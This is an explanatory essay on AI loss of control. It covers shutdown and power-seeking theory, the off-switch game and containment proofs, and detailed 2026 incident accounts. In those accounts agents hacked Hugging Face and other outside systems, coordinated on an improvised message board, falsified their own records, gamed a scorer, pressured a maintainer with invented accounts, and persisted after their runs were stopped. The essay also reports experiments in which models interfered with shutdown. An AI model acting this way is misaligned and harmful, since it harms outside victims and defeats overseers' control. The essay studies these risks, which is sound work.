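These theorems answer the complaint that expecting a machine to avoid shutdown merely projects human instincts onto it, but they rest on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally and see the whole state of its world, and the count gives every reassignment equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, so some reward functions are likelier than others. They only conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone. Turner has since called optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. His work with Tadepalli drops the assumption of optimality and covers many ways of making decisions, provided that changing a setting can redirect the decisions towards different outcomes.

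Thorstad challenges the argument from counting states with an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. Dreamland contains more states than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would behave this way, designers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if they would recognise that all these states amount to being switched off, we can infer little about their behaviour from the number of states.

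This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the proportion of reward functions as a probability. Thorstad adds that he is unlikely to harm an old lady at a crossing, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her, because his upbringing gave him decent values. The comparison assumes that training gives an AI decent values, as upbringing does for most people. Critics of AI companies doubt this, and the theorems cannot settle the question because they do not model training.

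Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to add training to the model. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they assume that training makes an agent behave well in every state it has visited, but leaves all possible rewards for unvisited states equally likely. When the agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, swapping two rewards in any reward function that favours shutting down gives an equally likely one that favours carrying on, at least if the agent is patient enough. The more alternatives to shutting down the agent has, the less likely it is to shut down.

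Thorstad objects that the assumption of equal likelihood doesn't fit anything we know about modern models. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. The objection seems right, since a system that learned nothing general would be useless. But Thorstad accepts a weaker worry, that ordinary training may include few shutdown requests and few situations where a catastrophe is possible, so there is less reason to trust what a model has learned about them.

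### The shutdown problem

Developers might instead try to build an agent that doesn't mind being switched off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. His theorems suggest that this is surprisingly hard. Under some innocent-looking conditions, an agent that prefers one outcome to the other will try to prevent or cause the pressing accordingly. An earlier abstract of the paper adds that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate the button. This is a problem for developers, who want agents that can work patiently on long projects.

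Thorstad replies that what an agent prefers in general can differ from what it prefers once it has been given an order. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but he drops it when told to. A request to shut down likewise gives an AI new information. The request suggests that carrying on may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to stop. Thornley's condition that the agent attaches no importance in itself to whether it has manipulated the button is much less plausible once someone has asked it to stop.

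The reply works for an AI that cares about what people want, or at least about the harm they are warning it of, but it offers no protection against an AI that cares about neither. Thorstad argues that people who believe in the danger must argue that AI would be that indifferent. He notes that his dog does not always obey him but will not eat him, and says that showing AI will not always do what we want is likewise far from enough.

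Making agents neutral about shutdown can also make them worse at their tasks. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to show no preference between longer and shorter lives, while still using their time well. In Thorstad's example, an agent has two moves to collect two coins, but can press a button that gives it three more moves. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins. A neutral one presses it only half the time, even if the extra moves would let it collect a thousand coins. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax, and wants better evidence that shutdown resistance is a serious danger before developers accept it. That is reasonable for a coin-collecting program, but the developer of a system that could do irrecoverable harm might sensibly accept the loss before that evidence is available.

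### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a robot that is trying to benefit a human but is unsure what would benefit her. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives her the chance to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits and she always makes the right choice, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot has no special rule about off switches, but it does better by leaving its own alone because her decision depends on whether the action is good, which the robot doesn't know.

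If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and the value of waiting falls to 6 − 10e. This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. In general, with these payoffs, a robot that expects its action to do good should defer only if the overseer is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. The required standard rises quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

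| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Deferring is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never better |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a perfect overseer, and loses by deferring to one who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar pattern in a model where people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch.

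An AI can be confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines systems that have learned a mistaken idea of what the human wants. In one example, the designers have forced the AI to obey a shutdown instruction, but it can avoid the situation in which the human could give one. The human still gets her chance to stop the AI if avoiding that situation slightly lowers the AI's reward, but not if it slightly raises it. The shutdown button therefore fails when people need it, because the AI's error about its goal also affects its decision about whether to let them use the button.

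Other work has found more ways for the robot's deference to fail. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI may do better by disabling its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational, because each may know things the other doesn't, and a rational person with poor information can still choose wrongly. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning, or might not be sure of learning what we really prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also recognise that an AI with other sources of information might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

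Making an AI uncertain about what people want helps only up to a point. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is fallible, the AI needs some uncertainty to leave the off switch alone. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes a robot useless, and that the problem worsens as the robot has more actions to choose between. A robot with no idea what anyone wants cannot propose a sensible action. Ideally, a robot would be exactly as uncertain as the facts justify, but nobody trains today's language models by directly setting how uncertain they are.

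The off-switch game is a counterexample to the idea that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being switched off. But it offers little reassurance about an AI that is better than its overseers at most things. Such an AI could correctly conclude that its overseers are wrong more often than it is, and would then need some other reason to let them stop it.

### Undecidability

Some writers claim to prove that no one could control a sufficiently advanced AI. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) bases its argument on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. In the 1930s Turing showed that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every program and input.

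The proof that containment is undecidable is short:

1. Suppose there were a checker that could always tell whether a program would harm people.
2. Take any program at all, and build a new one that first runs it in isolation and then, if it stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if the original program stops.
4. The checker could therefore tell us whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. So no such checker exists.

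This argument is sound, but it establishes less than the title suggests. It shows that no single method gives the right answer for every program, though people may still be able to get the right answer for any particular program. For example, anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems even though there is no general method for deciding whether a mathematical statement is true.

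Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly, as a method that blocks a program whenever it would do harm and allows it otherwise. An inspector who approved only the programs she could prove harmless would not meet this definition, because she would block many harmless programs, but none of the programs she approved would do harm. The theorem also does not rule out an operator cutting the power after an hour, whatever the program is doing.

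Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification, which means proving facts about software, works only for very restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence that could help with epidemics or climate change would have to take in the state of the whole world and could not be restricted in this way. This judgement about what a useful AI would need may be true, but their proof does not establish it. They also admit that we run billions of programs without any guarantee of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that our phones will not start a nuclear war. They say it is not obvious whether that confidence could extend to a superintelligence.

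Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result but argue that developers could build AI from parts already proved safe, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards. For example, a filter could replace any unacceptable output with a harmless default, and a counter could force the system to stop after a fixed number of steps. Someone would still have to write a filter that could recognise harmful outputs, which is most of the difficulty. An agent may also do harm through a series of outputs that are each acceptable on their own.

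For real computers, the more pressing obstacle is the number of possible inputs. Someone could in principle test every input to a system that always stops and accepts inputs of a fixed length, but there are more possible 300-bit inputs (about 40 characters of text) than atoms in the observable universe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) restates the impossibility result as the claim that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all inputs. This is a good reason to distrust any claim to have proved a general AI safe in every situation. But engineers do not test aircraft in all possible weather conditions either, and controlling a system does not require certainty about everything it might do.

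The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the wider claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any means. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains that he distinguishes systems by how freely they interpret what people want. A system under explicit control does exactly what it is told, which is dangerous because people's orders are careless. At the other extreme, a system under delegated control does what it predicts people would approve of, without waiting for a command. Systems in between apply common sense to orders or try to infer the intention behind them. Each step away from literal obedience avoids some accidents but makes the system's behaviour harder to predict and therefore to control.

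This trade-off is real, and employers know it well, but it shows only that control is never complete. Yampolskiy also correctly observes that no system can obey the order "Disobey me", but an AI that fails to obey a paradoxical order may still stop when someone turns it off. His claim that people could not keep a powerful AI in an isolated environment rests mostly on other researchers' judgements. He also cites the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, but notes that it holds only for arbitrary programs. Those judgements may be correct, but they concern what a very capable system could do against particular defences, which is a question for engineering and evidence.

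### The current dispute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, still holds the strongest version of the case. Its essay *The Problem* (2024) says that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI's researchers think such an AI would very probably pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones. *The problem* (2025), the version on the forum LessWrong, adds that most of the goals such an AI could have would be very bad for people.

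Russell's position is less absolute. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels reports a podcast in which Russell describes a point at which AI can achieve its objectives whether or not we share them. An earlier point comes when the time left is shorter than the time we need to learn how to control such systems. Russell says most of the people he talks to think we have already passed this earlier point. Gardels's headline goes further than the words he quotes. The claim is also hard to check, because nobody knows how much time is left or how long it will take to learn how to control these systems. Russell still thinks people might coexist with them indefinitely if designers build in safety from the beginning.

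Critics object that real AI systems are not the single-minded maximisers that the theory describes. A language model learns from varied text and then from many kinds of feedback, so it may end up with a mixture of habits and aims rather than a single goal. Thorstad notes that philosophers dispute whether such systems can be well described as maximising goals. Systems with inconsistent aims are less likely to carry out a long, secret plan to take over.

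But an AI doesn't need a consistent lifelong goal to resist correction. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for long projects, so developers train agents to overcome obstacles. An agent may then treat a shutdown order as another obstacle. Experiments have produced behaviour like this in some models. Competition also favours agents that stay on course for longer, so today's inconsistency may not last. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that an AI would plan a takeover than to doubt that it would resist correction during a particular task.

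Another objection is that training shapes an AI's aims well enough. Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, and it refused. Its reply was that its purpose would be to save lives and avoid unnecessary harm. Older thought experiments assumed that someone would have to write human values into a machine as a simple formula. Language models have learned much about those values from text, so anyone who relies on the older examples now has to explain why that knowledge would not guide the models' behaviour.

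The usual explanation is that knowing what people value is different from acting on it, just as a swindler can understand honesty without being honest. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what it would do with real power, since a misaligned system that wanted people to trust it would give the same answer. Thorstad himself says that such a system would be unlikely to tell us its plans. Good answers alone therefore cannot establish how a model would act, though this does not show that GPT-4o was hiding anything.

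The deeper disagreement is about what happens as training continues. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped to develop training from human feedback, argues that accepting correction can be self-reinforcing. If training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown, a roughly deferential system will let people correct its remaining faults, and so become more deferential. Others fear that a system that acquires a wrong aim early on might behave well in training to keep developers from changing it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that no result yet decides between these views. MIRI's confidence therefore lacks the support it needs. Most possible goals may well be bad for us, but this matters only if training selects among them more or less at random, an assumption Thorstad also disputes in the theorems.

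Finally, critics say that intelligence is not the same as power. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, argue that people decide what an AI system can access and do. MIRI replies that computers usually overtake people soon after matching them, and often by a wide margin. The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and played it better than any human within three days. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Nobody can practise taking over a country that way, and much of what gives people power, such as trust, property or a seat in government, takes time and other people's cooperation to acquire.

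In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that would have fewer of these limits. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could do anything a person can do through a computer, and could work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei stresses that such AI may not arrive soon and that its risks may not materialise, and he grants that the physical world might slow it down. But millions of fast, skilled copies could gain power in ordinary ways, by earning money, writing software and persuading people. Much would still depend on what people allowed them to do, but a company that wants an AI to run a project for weeks without supervision has to give it accounts, a budget and some authority over other systems, all of which it could use to resist correction.

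## What incidents and experiments show

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked outsiders' computer systems without being asked to. Until then, the case for active loss of control had rested mostly on theory and laboratory experiments. At the start of the year, Bengio and colleagues had concluded in the safety report that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but were not capable enough to cause a loss of control.

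### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes and meant them to work alone and without internet access. To measure everything the models could do, it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

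Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

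The trouble began two months earlier, in training, with tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent kept trying, and attempted to break into an internal service that supplies software to agents. On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing data file, left a note in the same service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet. Some of the cheating earned high scores, so training reinforced it. OpenAI's later review found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply as one training run progressed.

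OpenAI unknowingly erased the agents' message board in early July, when it rebuilt the service after an outage. It restarted its tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. Late the next day, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held off submitting the flags because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. METR explains that OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so submitting the flags would have earned full marks. Hundreds of the agents instead spent days looking for a way to fool the check they expected.

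The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid getting in each other's way. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. But the coordination was often poor. One agent announced a plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as agreement.

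The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them. Early the next day agents could read private files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon they could run their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, according to OpenAI, they had administrator access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 of the programs that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

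METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. That rate may not hold for AI agents in general, since the agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, and many had found it because they were already looking for a way to cheat. Once such agents were in contact, though, very little seems to have held them back.

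At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face had meanwhile detected the intrusion, and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

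The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster. Some of the agents that reached it were running on a different unreleased model. They had regained access using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, even though the first agents' runs had been stopped.

### The missed warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

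| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
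| 5 July | Signs that agents had gained administrator rights over the software service | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI began to stop the tests, and connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

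The responders on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, had most of the important facts. They knew that agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them, and they knew which test the agents came from. The failure therefore lay less in detection than in judgement and authority. In *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, Leech and Fraser (2026) count three occasions on which OpenAI detected a problem and then dismissed it or failed to pass it on. They also complain that neither report examines whether the company was negligent. Carlucci and colleagues had found a similar lack of authority in AI companies' published rules, which named nobody who could reduce a system's deployment.

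OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts, but had not used them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But a known attack is easier to recognise than a new one, and an alert would not have helped if the staff on call had again let the test continue.

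Shutting everything down also took days. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI reported that the research models were shut down by 23 July, but six days later it found another version from the same family still running.

### Why the agents did it

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

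The two reports disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI's account is that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that they were more interested in learning how to trick the scorer, since many were already confident that no solution existed. It had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

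| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Leech and Fraser read the third row as evidence that two-thirds of these agents were seeking power. That reads more into the label than it supports, and METR had no time to check the label in detail. Most of the agents seem to have sought credentials because these might help them or their peers pass a test. Still, this is close to what the theory of instrumental goals predicts, since even this trivial aim gave the agents a reason to gain access to other people's computers.

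More surprisingly, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs or ruin their scores, because the results might help the others. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part. One agent with plenty of budget left hesitated, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." These cases are consistent with Omohundro's argument, which gives an agent a reason to keep running only while it can still serve its aim. They suggest that when many agents share an aim, the group may persist even if its members do not try to preserve themselves.

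The agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong. One noted that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. In another case, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea after a second agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. Such objections rarely changed much, though. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted the word GO and a six-minute deadline.

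METR searched the transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the attack. It found three to six among about 1,300, and none of them told a human. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no obvious way to report the attack and did not look for one.

At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain altered entries. All the altered entries METR found were small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and seldom reasoned about hiding anything from people. That is less sinister than a plot against OpenAI, but a false record can still mislead a human investigator.

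### How reliable the investigation is

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. They therefore gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR says it cannot rule out that Sol lied to them.

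This is a small example of passive loss of control, and it happened during an investigation of active loss of control. The investigators had good reason to delegate, since they could not otherwise have done the job in the time they had. They checked what they could, but they had to accept many conclusions they could not verify.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, which excluded the earlier events in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. It could also redact confidential details. METR was satisfied that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report says otherwise. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent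 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI has still not disclosed everything.

The biggest gap is that the investigation's scope did not include how training produced this behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to search the training data, and ideally to remove parts of it and see whether the behaviour changes. For now, OpenAI has given the only account of the training.

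The findings about the timeline and the number of agents are better supported than those about motives. They rest on a message archive that covers nearly all of the agents' communication, and Hugging Face also observed the attack as a target. The claims about motives depend much more on the AI system's summaries.

The incident was a deviation, though a serious one, on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. The known damage consists of exposed credentials, a limited amount of private data, and the cost of repairs and delayed research, which appears to be well below their $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control. The incident was more persistent than an ordinary malfunction, because it went on for days and outlasted the agents that began it. It does not count as loss of control under the safety report's definition, because regaining control was expensive but not extremely so,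 but it clearly does under the literal wording of the EU's Code of Practice, since OpenAI could not reliably direct its models.

### The Anthropic and AISI incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In September, Anthropic published its assessment that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it.

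If a model mistakes a real environment for a simulation, better information might correct the error. It is more worrying if the model carries on despite evidence that the environment is real, because more evidence may not help. An incident at AISI allowed researchers to examine this difference more closely.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge 122 times. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. However, the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

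The worst case AISI found involved an open-source project, which anyone can propose changes to. An agent submitted malicious code, researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to pressure one maintainer into approving it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which cites Reuters, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, helped stop the attack. Demir warned the maintainer, and the agent used a false account to try to discredit him.

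AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The activity had begun on 25 July. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, so this too was a deviation, and a milder one than the attack on Hugging Face. But AISI acknowledges that in several cases only alert individuals prevented something worse.

No agent broke out of its sandbox in this case. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the models' hacking filters, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

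On 23 October AISI published a follow-up study of why Mythos 5 had attacked. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked no less often. When they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. The model may not have believed what it was told, but the result counts against the idea that it simply lacked the information, and supports the point that knowing what people value is different from acting on it. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays but remarked more often that they were being tested, so the replays alone cannot show whether they have become safer or only better at recognising a test.

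### The evidence from experiments

Incidents show what AI systems have done under real conditions, but only experiments can vary one condition at a time. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies relevant to active loss of control, looking at eight properties that might enable an AI to escape control. They asked whether each study measured the property it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Three of the reviewers answered these questions independently and settled disagreements by majority vote.

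| Property | Rating of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (earning a high score in an unintended way) | Weakly plausible |
| Agency (pursuing complex goals independently) | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong aim from training) | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
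| Autonomous replication | Speculative |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible |

Their overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the strength of the evidence, meaning that the studies point towards the danger but have serious weaknesses. It is not an estimate of probability, so someone who accepts the verdict could consistently put the chance of losing control at 1% or at 50%.

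The third weakness is the most common. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in the real world. This may never change for the most dangerous properties. For example, a fully realistic test of whether an AI can spread across the internet would require letting it try. The selection of studies is also biased, because Uuk and colleagues chose them partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones.

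The review also covers only models released up to mid-2025. Its rating for situational awareness was the least stable, because stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring "weakly plausible". That rating already looks dated. A year later, OpenAI's agents identified which test they were taking, had read the paper about it and reasoned about how it would be scored. Their awareness was far from perfect, since they were wrong about the scoring, but they acted on it for days.

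The experiments closest to the theory in the last section test whether models resist being shut down. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. They recorded whether the models interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Several leading models sometimes did, even when instructed not to, and the rate of interference reached 97% in the most extreme condition.

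How often models resisted depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. The result is therefore stronger evidence that models can put finishing a task above an order to stop than that they have a stable desire to survive. This fits the incidents of 2026, in which agents also treated restrictions as obstacles to a task.

Results on self-replication depend on how much help the model gets. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan and colleagues told two freely downloadable models to copy themselves, and gave them software tools and access to the computer they ran on. One succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) separately tested the tasks that a model would face when replicating in the outside world. The best model passed at least one version of most tasks, but models still struggled to get past identity checks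 and to set up copies that would keep running. Copying files is easier than keeping a copy running, which requires a computer that someone pays for or one whose owner does not notice the copy.

These results are from 2025 or earlier, and the hacking skill that agents showed in July 2026 would probably make some of the remaining steps easier. But OpenAI's agents broke into computers and used them to gather information and pass messages, which is different from keeping a copy of a large model running on them.

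### Four ways to read the evidence

Some people doubted from the start that the Hugging Face incident was as significant as OpenAI suggested. The security expert Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called the company's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A company that sells powerful AI may gain from stories about how powerful it is. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains instead that few people seem ready to face what the incident implies. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. These interests give little reason to doubt the basic facts, because Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI did, and outside investigators have read the agents' transcripts.

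The more useful disagreement is about what kind of failure this was. Reckless pursuit of a task best fits the agents' own reasoning. They were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the transcripts suggests that they sought freedom or power for its own sake. This is only partly reassuring, because the theory of instrumental goals never required an AI to seek those things for their own sake. The agents' instructions for ExploitGym were to use one particular weakness in one particular program, and many of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face went beyond this, so they were not merely following orders too literally.

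**Artificial test conditions** made the behaviour more likely. The agents had impossible tasks, very large budgets and no filters. OpenAI later found that giving its models the instructions and software used in its customers' versions could reduce their tendency to attack outside infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Leech and Fraser think the incident is consistent with the hypothesis that severe misalignment currently depends on context, and that conditions such as impossible tasks bring it out.

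Agents can also face impossible tasks outside tests. The first attempted break-in and the first note on the message board came from agents that could not open a file, which is an everyday problem in offices. A hundredfold reduction in misbehavior may also leave considerable risk when there are enough agents. If 5% of agents misbehaved without safeguards and 0.05% with them, a company running a million agents would still have 500 misbehaving agents. These rates are invented because nobody has measured how often agents act this way in ordinary use, and AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

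**Poor security practice** partly explains why the incidents went so far and lasted so long. OpenAI did not run its monitors on the tests where it had removed other safeguards, and it resumed testing before it understood what had happened. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider its policy on internet access as models improved. Better practice would have helped whatever the agents' motives were, but the agents also found and combined flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Organisations that specialise in testing dangerous AI made these mistakes, so less careful ones probably will too.

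Whether this was **an early form of active loss of control** depends partly on the definition. The agents did get around human oversight, which is what the term means, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But losing control of some agents for a few days is much less serious than losing it irreversibly. In all the incidents, the agents had narrow aims that came from their immediate tasks, and no evidence has emerged that they planned anything beyond those tasks.

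The incidents also did not test how such agents would react to people trying to stop them. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent assumed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another considered getting new credentials, and a third thought about telling the others that the old ones no longer worked. In the excerpts METR published, none of the three seems to have realised that anyone had intervened.

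## Stopping an AI that is already out of control

OpenAI took days to shut down agents that were running on its own systems and were not trying to survive. An AI that had spread to other people's computers and resisted shutdown would be harder to stop. The added difficulty would depend on where it was running and who relied on it.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that shutting down an AI is fairly straightforward if it runs only in data centres, because people can find the machines and cut the power. They do not know whether anyone could shut down an AI that has spread widely across personal computers. Shutdown stops being practical at some point between these two cases, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the location of that point among the field's open questions.

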